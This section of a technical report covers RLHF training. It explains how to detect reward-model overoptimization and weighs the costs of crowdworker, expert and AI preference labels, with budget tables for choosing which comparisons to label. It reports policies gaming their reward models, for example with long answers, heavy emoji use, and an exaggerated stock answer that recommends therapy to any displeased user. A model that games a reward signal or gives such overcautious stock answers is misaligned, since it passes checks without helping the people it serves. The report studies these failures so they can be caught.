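A developer can check for disagreement between reward models without collecting any new labels. In Anthropic's split-label test, the two sets of reward models gave a policy similar scores early in training. Later, the reward models not used to train the policy gave it lower scores than the ones it was optimizing. Reward models in an ordinary ensemble can diverge in the same way.

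Meta saw a larger gap between reward models with version 12 of its character model. The reward model for user traffic gave the new version a 70.7% win rate over the old one, while the one for internal traffic gave it only 43.7%. In a seven-day test with real users, engagement depth, a measure of how much active users engaged, fell by 2.9%. The team has since tried to keep predicted win rates below 65%, and ideally near 60%. That rule comes from a handful of releases of one product, and engagement is not the same as quality, so other developers would need to find their own threshold.

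Changes in style are another warning. Emoji use jumped in versions 11 and 12 of Meta's model, and Gao and colleagues mention optimized policies that wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. Nie and colleagues track length, formatting, emoji and stock phrases in the preferred and rejected responses, and in the policy's output after each stage of training. Comparing the preferred responses with the rejected ones shows whether the labels reward a habit.

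The most direct sign that new labels are needed is a proxy reward that keeps rising while people see no improvement. If people make 100 new comparisons between the current policy and an earlier snapshot, the standard error of the win rate is about 5 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a predicted win rate of 65% from an actual rate of 50%, but not to detect a small shortfall. It makes sense to collect this sample when ensemble disagreement or changes in style suggest a problem, and to use the result to decide whether to pay for a full round of labels.

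Checking the reward model's accuracy takes more care, because single labels are noisy. In one of Meta's tests, training raised accuracy from 59.0% to only 60.2% on pairs with one randomly chosen label each, but from 66.8% to 71.0% on pairs where three annotators agreed. A developer who relied on single labels could easily have concluded that training had barely helped.

A policy can also reach the limit of what its labels cover on one type of prompt before another. Some of Anthropic's early policies answered every remotely sensitive question in the same exaggerated way, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Their scores on harmlessness prompts had reached the upper end of the range in the labeled data, while those on helpfulness prompts were still well inside it. Buying more harmlessness labels of the same kind would not have solved this, because the researchers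 had asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmful response, so the labels contained little about what an excellent answer to a harmful request looks like. They partly fixed the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts, and planned to ask for the best response in future. Before paying for more labels, a developer should check each type of prompt separately and make sure the labelers are being asked the right question.

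### What ordinary and expert labels cost

For ordinary comparisons, the estimate of $1.30 to $1.55 from Banerjee and colleagues is a reasonable planning figure. It is based on what one project reported paying crowdworkers in 2022 and covers only their labor, so recruitment, training and quality checks are extra.

The price of an expert comparison depends mostly on the hourly rate and the time it takes. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practicing lawyers compare pieces of legal work, which took a median of 1.92 minutes per pair. They valued the lawyers' time at $125 or $1,000 an hour, depending on how each lawyer was recruited, or about $4 or $32 per comparison. These are estimated values rather than payments, since some of the lawyers worked for free. Working this quickly may also have lowered the quality of the judgments, since about two thirds of the lawyers' above-chance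 preference for the better work was associated with its length.

*ProMedical* (2026) paid licensed physicians $4 per comparison. Each comparison took about 30 minutes, including time to check detailed criteria, so the pay was about $8 an hour. Many developers would have to pay far more. At $125 an hour, each comparison would cost $62.50.

Developers can get more from expensive human labels by using them to guide an AI labeler. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, language models working alone matched verified human labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. When given human guidance and similar human-labeled examples, they matched 93% and 84%. Banerjee and colleagues instead pooled human and AI labels, spending 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on the human labels and the rest on AI labels. The mixture almost always did worse than the better of the two sources alone.

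### When selecting comparisons pays

Fresh labels can be random or selected, and selection costs money too. Let p be the price of a label, c the cost of selecting it, and s the number of baseline labels that one selected label replaces. Getting the same result costs s · p with baseline labels and p + c with a selected one, so selection pays when

c < (s − 1)p,

before fixed costs such as engineering time. A saving of 33% means s ≈ 1.5, and a saving of 68% means s ≈ 3.1. These are the savings that Melo and colleagues measured on existing human labels.

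| Price per label | Highest c at a 33% saving (about 0.5p) | Highest c at a 68% saving (about 2.1p) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1.30 | $0.65 | $2.76 |
| $4 | $2.00 | $8.50 |
| $32 | $16.00 | $68.00 |

Computing costs should usually be well below these limits. Banerjee and colleagues paid one to two cents to generate a pair of responses and have a 32-billion-parameter model judge it 32 times. At that rate, generating and scoring 16 candidates, or eight pairs, would cost about 8 to 16 cents. A larger policy would cost more, but the cost would have to be several times higher to cancel a 33% saving on ordinary labels.

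The value of s is much less certain. If random pairs from the current policy work as well as selected ones, s is 1 and any spending on selection is wasted. Selected pairs may also take people longer to judge, which would raise the cost per label. At s = 1.5, the saving disappears if selected labels cost 50% more than random ones, even if selection is free.

### A worked budget

A developer with $13,000 could buy 10,000 ordinary comparisons at $1.30 each. Three rounds are sensible, given where the gains leveled off for Wolf and colleagues. Each round uses 400 labels to compare the new policy with the previous one, which costs $1,560 over the three rounds. The remaining $11,440 buys 8,800 training labels, or about 2,930 per round. At the pace of the Skywork annotators, each round would take between one and two weeks.

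If selection reduces the number of labels needed by 33%, about 5,870 selected labels would replace those 8,800. Including 15 cents per label for selection, they would cost about $8,510, or $2,930 less. Building and testing the selection system must cost less than that to save money overall, and $2,930 may cover only a few days of an engineer's time. The next table shows the same calculation for expert labels.

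| Price per label | Cost of 10,000 labels | Cost of 8,800 random training labels | Cost of 5,870 selected ones | Most that set-up can cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1.30 | $13,000 | $11,440 | $8,510 | $2,930 |
| $4 | $40,000 | $35,200 | $24,350 | $10,850 |
| $32 | $320,000 | $281,600 | $188,610 | $92,990 |

For a single project whose labels don't require experts, random pairs from the current policy are therefore the better default. Selecting which pairs to label becomes attractive when experts do the labeling or when several projects can share the selection system.

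The developer does not have to commit to all three rounds. With 400 comparisons, a new policy needs to win about 55% of them to be two standard errors above an even split. If it falls short, the developer should look for the cause before buying the next batch. The reward model may still be too inaccurate, the KL weight may be wrong, or the policy may already be about as good as these labels can make it.
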